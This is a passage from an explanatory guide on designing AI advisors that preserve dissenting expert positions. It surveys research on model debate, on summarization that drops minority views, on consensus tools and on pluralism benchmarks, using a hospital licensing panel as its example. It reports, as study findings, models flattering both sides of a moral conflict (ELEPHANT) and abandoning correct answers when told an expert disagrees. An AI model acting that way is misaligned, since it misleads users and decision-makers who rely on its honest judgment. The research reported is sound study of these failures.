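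Far more disagreement remained in He and colleagues' study than in Shu's experiment. The two studies used different models and tasks, and He and colleagues gave each participant a role, including an auditor whose instructions emphasized resisting conformity. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered, but together they suggest that debate doesn't always end in unanimity.

One way to find the correct dissenters is to have another model read the debate and judge it. The table compares this method with two alternatives.

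| Who decides when to overturn the majority | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| A small trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o did more harm than good because it overturned the majority too often. Its reversals were right 42.7% of the time, compared with 25.5% for reversals chosen at random, so the debates gave it some useful information. But overturning a majority improves accuracy only if the reversals are right more than half the time. He and colleagues blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. That is plausible, but their comparison with the classifier doesn't isolate this cause. The classifier overturned a majority only when its estimated probability that the dissenter was right passed a high threshold,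 and GPT-4o had no such safeguard.

The classifier is an ordinary statistical model that uses 22 features of each debate, including how often each side changed position, how much support its reasoning received and whether the dissenter raised new arguments. GPT-4o supplied some of the features by grading the reasoning, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each test, sometimes on very few disagreements, which they warn may exaggerate the gain. With one threshold for all six tests, the gain was 1.1 points.

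A builder needs a set of past disagreements with known answers to train such a classifier. Like Cooke's model and the surprisingly popular rule, the classifier therefore suits questions of fact, such as the risk of re-identification, but not conflicts of values.

### Telling a model that an expert disagrees

An advisor built on attributed positions will often read that an expert disagrees with the answer it was about to give. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how models respond to such disagreement. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions, each with an excerpt from a medical abstract, a scientific abstract or a contract that was meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, they told it in a new prompt, without giving reasons, that another assistant specialized in the field had given the opposite answer. The table gives average accuracy before and after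 this prompt for five main models and four newer ones.

| Field | Main models, before | Main models, after | Newer models, before | Newer models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87.3% | 79.3% | 90.4% | 87.3% |
| Science | 86.0% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| Law | 85.9% | 77.0% | 88.5% | 83.7% |

Accuracy fell for all five main models, by amounts ranging from 1.9 points for Mistral 7B to 16.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 85.3% to 69.2%). Among the newer models, GPT-5.6-terra fell from 89.2% to 80.4%, Grok 4.5 from 90.0% to 85.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash by 2.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 rose slightly, from 89.2% to 89.6%, but it changed only seven answers. The two groups aren't directly comparable because the newer models answered only 250 questions and their prompts were built differently.

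The losses follow from simple arithmetic. If a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and abandons one in ten of them, it loses nine. It has only ten wrong answers, so it must correct nine of them to break even. In general, if a share *a* of the first answers is right, revision improves accuracy only when

(rate of changing wrong answers) / (rate of changing right answers) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

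A model that is right 90% of the time becomes more accurate by revising its answers only if it is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In one test where the opposing assistant also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Because almost 92% of its first answers had been right, its accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

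The experiment doesn't show that real expert advice is harmful, because the "expert" was only labeled as another AI assistant and always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. A real lawyer disagrees for a reason and may be right more often than the advisor. If the lawyer is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, an advisor that always defers gets 60 right instead of 40. The danger is that a model defers to an expert without judging whether that expert is likely to be right.

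Describing the disagreeing assistant as "specialized" accounts for only part of the effect. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9% when a specialist did. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 22.0% and 23.3%, so disagreement alone accounted for most of the abandoned answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate with the specialist label than without it. In the most controlled comparison, which used identical arguments and changed only the description of the source, the label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. Across the four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points.

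For the hospital, this means that adding "four of five ethicists would refuse" to the advisor's prompt might make the advisor switch its verdict to refusal without weighing the point about consent. Quoting the finance specialists could push it the other way. The board would then receive a verdict that depends on which expert the prompt mentioned last.

Tang and Lin tested two partial remedies. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 that the specialist "may be wrong" cut the share of answers it changed from 7.8% to 1.4%. This is a reason to include each expert's confidence in the record. They also instructed models to revise an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, this cut harmful changes from 171 to 76 when the specialist gave no reasons, but it helped less when the specialist gave an argument, as real experts do.

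A safer design would separate two tasks that the experiment combined. One prompt could have a model check an objection's factual claims against the consent form or the statute, with the expert's name and field removed because the check doesn't require them. Another could have it report who holds each position and why, without having it choose a side. This report would include the names because the board needs them. Tang and Lin didn't test this design.

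### Debates without a right answer

All four studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count each change of mind as a correction or a mistake. Nobody can do that when an ethicist and a scientist rank consent and medical research differently. Agreement might be a good outcome if the participants have understood each other and found a reason they share.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog describes a panel of AI personas that debated who should get scarce ventilators. The intensive care nurse persona first voted for a policy that allowed doctors to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, but changed sides after a legal advisor persona explained the possible legal consequences. The change may have been a reasonable response to new information, but a reader who saw only the final vote wouldn't know that the nurse had changed sides, or that the reasons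 were legal rather than medical.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, studied contested questions more systematically. They took 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human judges had not reached consensus, and 1,044 public issues from news articles. They broke each case into separate facts and marked the facts that could change someone's judgment if left out. Each model in a group received some of the facts and an initial position, and the group then discussed the case for three rounds. The table covers the moral disputes, in groups where every model could see all the others' replies. It shows how many of the marked facts still appeared in at least one model's answer.

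| Model used for all participants | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 78% |

The largest losses were in GPT-4.1's discussions of news issues, where some groups had lost over 72% of the important facts after three rounds. The models' positions also converged, and the final ones tended to follow the underlying model's leanings. For the hospital, losing facts is a separate problem from getting a wrong answer. Suppose one role mentions that the consent form covers treatment only, and by the third round everyone is discussing "privacy concerns". The board could no longer tell which contract term or new consent would meet the objection.

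The study measures what each new round of answers contains, so a fact missing from a later round is still in the transcript if someone saved it. A language model chose the important facts, and human reviewers agreed only moderately with its choices. But the results suggest that debate can weaken dissent on questions of value too, by dropping the details that make a position worth hearing.

### A procedure for using debate

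The evidence supports a procedure that gives debate a limited job.

1. **Collect every answer blind, and only once.** Each role, model or human expert answers before seeing anyone else's view, and the software doesn't ask for a second look. Shu's results support this directly for models judging code. None of these studies tested it with human experts.
2. **Store the first answers.** The builder keeps each one as an attributed position and never overwrites it with a later one. Shu's blind votes exposed errors that the final votes hid, and Wan and colleagues found more of the important facts in early rounds. Whether a board makes better decisions with these records remains to be tested.
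3. **Check factual claims before the debate.** In Shu's experiment, outside evidence corrected a few majorities before the debate and none afterwards. A lawyer reading a consent form is a different kind of check from a program running tests, and no study here measured its effect.
4. **Use one round of debate to gather reasons.** The participants see the other positions and supply objections, missing facts and conditions under which they would change their answer. The builder adds these to the stored records. The studies didn't test debate with this restriction, since their participants all gave new answers as well. The better joint reports that Bokov and colleagues measured are encouraging, but they don't show that debate caused the improvement.
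5. **Don't force a consensus.** Anyone may change position, but the record should show both answers and the reason for the change. He and colleagues' finding that the dissenter was right in a quarter of split votes supports this for factual questions. For conflicts of values, the case rests on the board's need to know that the conflict exists.

No study here tested the five steps together, but they add little work for a builder who already runs a debate, who only has to save the first round and leave out the final vote. For the hospital, the advisor would keep the 14-to-6 split as the blind result. If a debate then led one lawyer to accept the license on condition that the records stay in the country, the advisor could report the original split, the one later change, and the condition that produced it.

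Models playing roles can help with the fourth step even when the builder has real experts. A model prompted to act as an ethicist can generate objections for the five human ethicists to accept or reject, which takes little of their time. Its vote shouldn't count towards the panel's total, because it would only add the underlying model's opinion, labelled as an ethicist's.

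## Writing one answer that keeps the dissent

A builder can also leave the language model as it is and keep each expert's positions, with the expert's name attached, in a separate store. When someone asks a question, software retrieves the relevant records and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes one answer from them. To change the advice, the builder edits a record instead of retraining a model, and a board member who doubts a sentence can look up the record behind it. But if none of the records bears on a question, the advisor has no expert advice on it. A minority position can also still be lost if the software doesn't retrieve it or the model leaves it out of the answer.

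### From the question to a list of positions

Retrieval software usually ranks stored texts by how similar they are to the question and keeps the top few. Suppose the store holds one record for each of the hospital's 20 experts and the software keeps five. All 20 records address the same question, so the ranking may depend on little more than wording. If the ranking is effectively random, there is a 13% chance that all five records favor licensing, and a 55% chance that the five include no record from either of the two lawyers who would refuse.

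Two searches reduce this risk. A search by claim finds every record that asserts or disputes something relevant, such as "patients agreed only to treatment", even if the expert was discussing a different deal. A search by holder then collects what the experts in each field think about those claims, so that a field with many records can't crowd out a field with few. The searches matter once the store covers hundreds of questions, since with 20 experts and one question the software could fetch everything.

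The software then groups equivalent positions, and a loose rule for what counts as equivalent can erase a dissent. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) uses a strict rule in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. His system builds a record for each of 138 Swiss lawmakers from 20 years of votes, speeches and party documents, in which the same policy often appears under different names. It merges two entries in a lawmaker's record only if the lawmaker took the same stance in both, both affect the same groups of people, and their labels are similar in meaning. A similar rule for the hospital would merge two positions only if they shared the same verdict, reason and conditions, which would keep the four ethicists separate from the two dissenting lawyers.

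Next, the software records where the groups disagree and whether a test could settle each disagreement. A test could settle the one about re-identification, but not the one about how much weight to give consent.

The model writes the answer only after that. It should take the verdict and the vote count from the records, because Tang and Lin found that models often switch their answer when they learn that an expert disagrees. Gudiño-Rosero takes a similar precaution by requiring a model's statement of a lawmaker's position to follow the lawmaker's recorded vote.

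### What goes missing when a model summarizes

Feng and colleagues' main model left about half of the specialist comments out of its answers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether such omissions affect minorities more. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and had language models summarize them. A small model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

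One definition of a minority was people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model's summaries represented these people less well than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The other definition used software to pick out the opinions with the most unusual content, and these were represented less well by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For groups chosen at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002.

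These gaps look small, but the best and worst of the 18 models in the study's wider comparison differed by only 0.07 in overall score. The scoring model is a larger source of doubt. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's own ratings, much better than the next-best model's 0.20 but still far from reliable.

Neither definition depends only on how many people hold a view. People who felt outnumbered often gave vague answers, such as that they needed more data, which any writer would struggle to represent. The search for unusual content is more relevant to the hospital. On tariffs, it covered supporters, opponents and people with no clear view separately, so it found people with unusual reasons for their stance, whether or not the stance was common. The equivalent on the hospital's panel would be the two dissenting lawyers. A summary could report that six experts would refuse and still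 leave out the lawyers' reason.

The two definitions also covered mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. A builder who checks only for minority verdicts will miss most of the unusual arguments.

### Deciding the content before writing

One remedy is to decide what the answer will contain before a model starts to write it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this on film reviews, with an average of 94 reviews per film. Their method has four steps:

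1. A language model reads each review and marks aspects of the film, such as plot, pacing and visuals, as good or bad. There are seven aspects in all.
2. A program considers every possible overall judgment of the film, of which there are 2⁷, or 128. It measures how far each one is from each review by counting the aspects on which they differ, and keeps the judgment with the smallest combined distance. If several tie, it averages them.
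3. A language model turns the result for each aspect into a short sentence.
4. The model combines the seven sentences into a paragraph.

They compared this with giving a model all the reviews and asking for a summary that reflected the full range of opinion. GPT-4.1 scored each summary out of ten for coverage of the reviewers' opinions and for contrast, meaning how clearly the summary showed disagreement.

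| Model writing the summary | Coverage, model combines reviews | Coverage, program combines reviews | Contrast, model combines reviews | Contrast, program combines reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The weaker models did much better with the program, partly because they had failed at the original task. In the paper's sample film, both Llama models responded to the full set of reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. Seven short sentences are much easier to work with. The stronger models covered opinions about as well without the program, and GPT-5 showed disagreement more clearly when it read the reviews itself. Explicit merging is therefore unlikely to improve coverage much for a builder using a current model.

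Aghaebe and colleagues present the merging rule as an alternative to majority voting, but on a single yes-or-no question the two can give the same result. Suppose the program adds up each verdict's distances from the answers of the hospital's panel. "License" differs from six experts' answers and "refuse" from 14, so the program keeps "license", as a vote would. If it instead used the distance to the most distant expert, the two verdicts would tie and the result would be "mixed", but a 19-to-1 panel would also be "mixed". In either case, the prompt for the third step includes only a 1 or a 0 for each aspect, so the writing model couldn't report a 14-to-6 split. Some of the high contrast scores may come from summaries that praise a film's visuals and criticize its plot, which doesn't show that reviewers disagreed about the plot.

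Merging has a clearer advantage when questions are linked, because the program can rule out contradictory combinations. In the earlier example of three judges, majorities found that licensing was lawful and safe but that the hospital shouldn't license. If the program considers only consistent combinations, the three judges' own sets of answers tie for the smallest total distance, at 4, while "unlawful, unsafe, refuse" has 5. Averaging the tied sets gives two-thirds for lawful, two-thirds for safe and one-third for licensing. These are the original vote shares, so even here the useful output is the vote count.

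For an advisor, the best part of this method is that the program determines the content before the model writes the answer. A builder can keep that order but have the program list each position, who holds it and why, instead of producing a single merged judgment. The model then has to express every position, and software or a person can check the draft against the list.

### Common ground or majority rule

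Even with a complete list of positions, the builder has to decide what the answer should achieve. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, looks for a statement that a whole group can endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-written by some of the machine's designers, explains how it works.

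Up to five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked voting rule called the Schulze method uses those predictions to pick the top drafts. The participants then rank the top drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts and ranks revised statements in the same way. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

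*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The drafting model alone did less well.

The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements, surprisingly, gave the minority more than its share. Perhaps the people who disagreed with the first draft had more to criticize. The voting rule does not protect minorities in this way. The Schulze method always picks a draft that would beat every other draft in a direct vote, if there is one, so a majority that prefers a one-sided statement can have it. Halpern and colleagues note that preference training tends to favor a broadly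 acceptable compromise instead. Tessler and colleagues point out that a builder could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight.

On the hospital's panel, the ethicists could write that patients never agreed to commercial research. A revised statement might then support licensing "with full respect for patients' wishes". The ethicists may prefer that to the first draft and even endorse it. But the board would read a widely supported statement and not learn that four of the five ethicists would reject licensing.

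Volpe raised a similar concern in 2025. As summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe objects that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never made consensus the goal that should structure deliberation. The paper concludes from this and other criticism that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that the machine doesn't inform participants, since its design assumes they already know the subject. That would matter on a mixed panel, where a finance specialist may never have read the consent form.

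Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for much larger groups could become short and bland, and that the reward model may misread people who express themselves in unusual ways. They suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two approaches that don't aim for a single statement. Pol.is groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments and shows where the groups differ. Fish and colleagues work on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions proportionally. For the hospital, a proportional set of ten would contain about seven statements in favor of licensing and three against.

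Gudiño-Rosero applies the opposite standard in another part of his thesis. He trains a small Llama model to list each participant's stance, count the stances and write a statement that follows the majority. He finds that 56.22% of the Habermas Machine's statements fail this majority rule. The machine was never meant to follow a majority, and a statement of common ground may take no clear side, so the figure shows how far apart the two aims are rather than how often the machine errs.

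Under the majority rule, the hospital's six dissenters would appear in the count, but the statement would favor licensing. They would have no influence over the result, though they could see why they lost, and nobody would have softened their position to make it acceptable. The rule doesn't require the statement to include their reasons, so the board might not hear about consent at all. The Habermas Machine gives dissenters influence over the wording but can hide that they disagree.

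### A specimen answer

Gudiño-Rosero suggests a better format in discussing the limits of his Swiss experiment, where models wrote party statements from lawmakers' records. A statement can include a minority's concerns and still hide the controversy, so he recommends that future systems give the party's recommendation explicitly and report where its representatives disagree. For the hospital, such an answer might read:

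> The panel recommends licensing the records by 14 votes to 6, but four of its five ethicists would refuse because patients agreed only to treatment, not to commercial research. All five scientists, all five finance specialists, three of the five lawyers and one ethicist are in favor. Their strongest reason is that the research could help future patients and the records carry no names. The other two lawyers are against, and doubt that the records would stay anonymous once the developer combined them with other data. If the consent form covers commercial research, or if patients give new consent, the ethicists' objection no longer applies as they stated it. If an independent test shows that the developer could identify patients, the panel should vote again. The panel had five experts from each field, and a different mix could have produced a different total.

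Everything in this answer except the suggestion of a new vote comes from the experts' records or the panel's makeup. The experts on each side should choose their own strongest reason, because a model might pick the one that is easiest to explain. A builder who thinks a majority shouldn't settle a conflict of values can replace "recommends licensing" with "is divided" and leave the rest unchanged.

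The format resembles a court judgment with a dissenting opinion. On many appeal courts, the majority decides the case, and judges who disagree can publish their reasons alongside the decision. A dissent shows the losing side that someone took its argument seriously, and later courts can return to it. In 1896, Justice Harlan alone dissented when the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. The court rejected segregation in public schools 58 years later. Similarly, the hospital can return to the ethicists' stored objection if patients complain or the law changes.

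Dissenting judges write their own opinions, whereas the advisor's model paraphrases the ethicists, so the ethicists should approve the wording or supply it themselves. A court's decision also binds the parties, but the hospital's board can side with the six. The board therefore needs the dissent before it decides, and few members will open a separate document to read it.

### Length, head counts and first lines

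Keeping the dissent doesn't have to make an answer too long. The specimen has fewer than 200 words, partly because the builder has already excluded positions that couldn't change the verdict or the terms. There is also some evidence that short texts can represent several views. Gudiño-Rosero limited his party statements to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. For five of the six parties, the final statement represented more of the party's internal groups than the full press release did on most of the legislative proposals tested. The share ranged from seven of 11 proposals for the right-wing Swiss People's Party to nine of ten for the centrist Die Mitte. However, models standing in for the lawmakers judged the statements, and press releases are meant to persuade voters, not to display divisions.

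If a panel had ten unresolved disagreements, the answer would need to be longer. The advisor could give the recommendation and the most serious objection first, then list the other objections below, each with the experts who hold it and a link to the record. It shouldn't merge objections to save space.

Head counts can also look more precise than they are. "Fourteen to six" is an exact count of this panel, but a reader could mistake it for a 70% chance that licensing is right. It also doesn't show what experts in general think. If the five ethicists had been a random sample of all medical ethicists, four refusals out of five would be compatible with a true refusal rate of anywhere from about 28% to 99%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. The specimen therefore uses whole numbers instead of percentages and describes the panel's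 makeup. Leaving the numbers out would be worse, because "some experts disagree" could describe one ethicist or four, and would invite false balance.

The specimen's opening sentence contains both the recommendation and the main objection because some readers stop after the first line. A summary that keeps only that sentence, such as a briefing note written by another model, will still include the ethicists' objection. The sentence has no room for the lawyers' doubt as well, so the builder has to choose which dissent goes first. The ethicists' objection is a reasonable choice here because it has the most support within a single field.

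Some people will still stop reading at "recommends licensing." When a decision is hard to reverse, the builder can have the answer open with the most important check: "Before licensing the records, read the consent form, because four of the panel's five ethicists would refuse if it covers only treatment." The vote and the recommendation can follow. A hurried board member would then at least know what to look up before the hospital hands over records it can't take back.

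## Testing whether minority positions survived

A builder can follow all of this advice and still produce an advisor that omits the ethicists' objection, because training, retrieval and summarizing can each lose it. A position can go missing in several ways that need different repairs, and one overall score would not show the cause. Five measures cover the main ways a position can go missing.

| Measure | Question | A failure in the hospital's advisor |
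|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the answer mention the position? | It never mentions consent |
| Validity | Does any expert hold the positions in the answer? | It proposes licensing only old records, which no expert suggested |
| Share | How often does the position appear by default? | It refuses in 4% of answers, and the target is 30% |
| Steerability | Can a user get the position by asking for it? | Asked for the ethicists' view, it argues for licensing |
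| Attribution | Does the answer credit the right people with the right reasons? | It says that the lawyers object about consent |

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani define the first two measures by comparing the positions in the model's answer with the positions that people hold:

coverage = positions in both sets / positions that people hold

validity = positions in both sets / positions in the answer

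Suppose the hospital's files contain four positions on licensing patient records: license them because the research could help patients, license them because the fee is good, refuse because patients never agreed, and refuse because the records may not stay anonymous. The advisor's answer gives the first three and adds two of its own, licensing only old records and paying each patient a share of the fee. Its coverage is 75%, because it gives three of the four positions in the files, and its validity is 60%, because three of the five positions it gives are in the files.

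Coverage doesn't penalize invented views, so a model trained for coverage alone has a reason to guess widely. An advisor that listed 40 positions, including the panel's four, would have 100% coverage but only 10% validity. Fu and colleagues' responses kept growing until the team also rewarded distinct views. Validity alone doesn't penalize missing views. An answer that gave only the research argument would score 100% for validity and 25% for coverage.

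Before calculating either figure, the builder has to merge paraphrases, so that three versions of the consent objection count once. The builder should also remove any expert positions that failed the earlier checks, or the advisor would lose points for omitting the repealed statute. An invented position may still be a good idea, and the advisor can offer it as long as the answer makes clear that it didn't come from the panel.

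Sampling settings can improve one measure at the expense of the other. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared people's creative responses with those of five small open models. In a task that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the share of human responses that had a close match among the models' responses from 21% to 50%. The share of model responses that resembled any human response fell from 97% to 92%. The models were especially likely to miss unusual human responses.

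A second group of people matched 89% of the first group's responses, so 89% is a fairer standard than 100%. A hospital could set its own standard this way by asking a few new experts the same question and counting how many of the original panel's positions they raise without help.

### Testing coverage with public opinion

Two recent benchmarks measure coverage on a large scale. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OvertonBench from the responses of a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The 60 questions concerned politics and values, such as whether the government should tighten gun control. Each participant answered three questions. For each question, they wrote a short opinion, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten opinions from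 other participants.

Software then used the k-means algorithm to group participants who agreed and disagreed with the same statements. It chose the number of groups for each question based on how cleanly they separated. Each group counts as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the model's answer is at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means "fully represented". The model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covers.

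The eight models, all now old, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. If a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69.

Model rankings depended heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on 15 political questions and first on 45 broader ones, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the others. So a hospital can't assume that a model with a good general score will cover disagreements about patient records.

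Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. This suits a builder who worries less about rare views, but it can hide the loss of a minority position. An answer that gave only the hospital panel's two arguments for licensing would score 0.5 without weights and 0.7 with them.

Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They gave it each participant's written opinion and ratings of other models' answers. On the 15 political questions, the resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, where 1 means an identical order.

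That figure makes the automated version look more reliable than it is. In each test, the researchers replaced the human ratings for one model and kept them for the other seven, so most of the ranking could hardly change. The paper's eight predicted scores have a correlation of only about 0.26 with the eight human scores. Gemini's predictions placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, although it was seventh in the human ratings. The human scores were close together, so small errors could change the order, but a builder still shouldn't choose between two similar models on this evidence.

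*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads on personal conflicts, economics and politics. Its method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single claims, groups the claims that mean the same thing, and checks which groups a model's response covers. PluralEval prompts the model for several opinions at once, for example ten, so it measures what a model can list on request more than what it would include without being asked.

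Their most useful finding for an advisor is that coverage fell, especially of opposing views, when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A stated belief also made GPT-4.1 worse at judging which opinions were popular. In a further check that Mundada and colleagues ran for reviewers, it picked the more popular of two opinions about personal conflicts 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% after the user stated a belief.

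*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for excessive agreement with users, gave models both sides of a moral conflict in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong. A hospital administrator who writes "we're keen to go ahead with this license" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks neutrally. The builder should test every question with no stated view, with a view in favor and with a view against, and compare coverage across the three versions.

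#### What these benchmarks leave out

OvertonBench uses questions that people can answer without specialist knowledge, and neither benchmark checks whether a viewpoint rests on a factual mistake. An expert panel needs that check, and it also faces disputes about facts, which opinion tests mostly avoid. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database. None reliably acknowledged the dispute, and turning on a reasoning mode did more harm than good.

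Finding viewpoints by clustering also requires more people than a panel has. OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question. With 20 experts, the groups would be tiny. If the experts voted only on verdicts, the six who would refuse would probably form one group, even though they have two different reasons. The attributed records already separate those reasons, so the hospital's builder can use the records instead of clustering.

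Neither benchmark tests attribution. Someone who feels an answer represents their opinion may not care who gets credit for it, but the hospital's board needs to know that the consent objection comes from four ethicists.

### Counting how often a position appears

The builder measures share by asking the advisor the same question many times, without naming a perspective, and counting the verdicts. Each request should start a new conversation and use the settings that users will get. Wu and Bodhwani warn that token probabilities, sampled answers and a model's own estimate of its percentages are different quantities, and the board will see only the sampled answers.

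Suppose 6 of 20 experts chose "refuse", so the target is 30%, but "refuse" appears in only 8 of the advisor's 200 answers. The measured rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. At a true rate of 30%, the builder would expect about 60 refusals, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 13, so the shortfall is too large to attribute to chance. This holds even if the builder treats the 20 experts as a random sample from a larger profession. Six refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 52% in that profession, and even 15% is well above the top of the advisor's interval.

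Detecting a rare position can take more samples than builders expect. If a position appears in 5% of answers, the chance of missing it in n answers is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten answers. A builder needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 299 if it appears in only 1% of answers.

The same calculation works for an advisor that should report the dissent in every answer. If 59 answers all mention the ethicists' objection, the advisor probably omits it less than 5% of the time.

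These figures assume the samples are independent. If the verdict depends on how users phrase the question, 200 answers to ten wordings contain less information than 200 answers to 200 wordings. At a temperature of zero, repeating one wording may add almost no information, so the builder should vary the wording.

Each position should also be counted separately, because the overall error can be small even when one position has disappeared completely. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example that fits the hospital's panel. People's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model's split 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance between them is only 0.1. In the hospital's case, the 10% would be the two lawyers, and the advisor would never mention their doubt about anonymity. The collision ratio can't reliably detect such a loss either, because it measures only how varied the answers are.

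### Asking for a position and checking who gets the credit

When a user asks for a perspective, a changed answer doesn't prove that the advisor has represented that perspective faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure whether the request brings the model closer to the people it names:

improvement = distance from those people by default − distance from them on request

Suppose two of the five lawyers (40%) would refuse, but the advisor refuses only 4% of the time by default, a gap of 36 points. If it refuses 90% of the time when someone asks for the legal view, the gap grows to 50 points, so the improvement is −14 points. The request had a large effect, but the advisor exaggerated the lawyers' caution instead of matching their real opinion.

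The builder should repeat the request in different words and include a field whose view is close to the default. All five finance specialists favor licensing, so asking for their view should barely change the verdict.

An advisor can score 100% on coverage and validity, and get the vote count right, but still misstate the experts' reasons. Suppose such an advisor reports that four ethicists doubt the records would stay anonymous and that two lawyers object about consent. If the ethicists actually object for a different reason, the board might pay for better technical protection, thinking this would satisfy them.

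To measure attribution, the builder can list every statement in the answer about who holds a position and why, then calculate the share that matches the records. Software can check names and vote counts, but a person has to check the reasons, preferably someone who holds the position.

### Who should judge the answers

The original dissenters know what they meant, so an ethicist would notice an answer that turned the consent objection into "privacy concerns", even if the builder missed it. OvertonBench relies on the same principle by having people who hold each view rate the answers.

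A panel can't use the same threshold, an average rating of 4, however, because averages mean little in small groups. If three ethicists rate an answer 5 and the fourth rates it 1, the average is 4 and the position counts as covered, although the fourth ethicist feels completely unrepresented. With so few people, the builder can read every rating and ask anyone who gives less than 4 what is missing or wrong.

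Dissenters may also want their position to sound stronger than their record supports. It helps to ask them whether the answer is accurate rather than persuasive enough, and to have an expert from the majority check the same answer. Neither the dissenters nor the majority expert should know which version of the advisor produced it.

Experts can't read thousands of answers, so most builders will use a language model as the judge for routine checks. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, released mainly in 2024 and 2025, on three skills such a judge needs.

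- **Matching an argument to an opinion.** The best model picked an opinion on the correct side 95.0% of the time, about as often as people did. It picked the exact opinion 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people. A judge with this weakness could recognize that an answer contains a case for refusal but confuse the ethicists' reason with the lawyers'.
- **Counting opinions.** On the passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the models' answers counted too many opinions, usually because they treated paraphrases as separate views. That would distort validity. People found this task hard too, with 44% of their counts exactly right.
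- **Finding the overall stance.** Every model misread 34 of the passages, and 20 of those conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. An answer that begins "Although four of the five ethicists would refuse" and then recommends the license has this structure.

Newer models probably do better, but the builder still has to check the judge on the advisor's own answers. Mundada and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found that the model judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Most of its errors came from being too lenient and accepting a related opinion as a match. They argue that this leniency affects all models equally, so comparisons between them still hold.

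An advisor's builder needs to know how often a minority position actually appears, and a lenient judge overstates that rate most when the position is rare. Suppose the consent objection appears in 8 of 200 answers, and the judge finds all eight but also wrongly finds it in a tenth of the other 192. It would report about 27, more than three times the true number. The builder can estimate and correct this error by having people label a sample of both the judge's "present" and "absent" verdicts.

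### Comparing results before and after each stage

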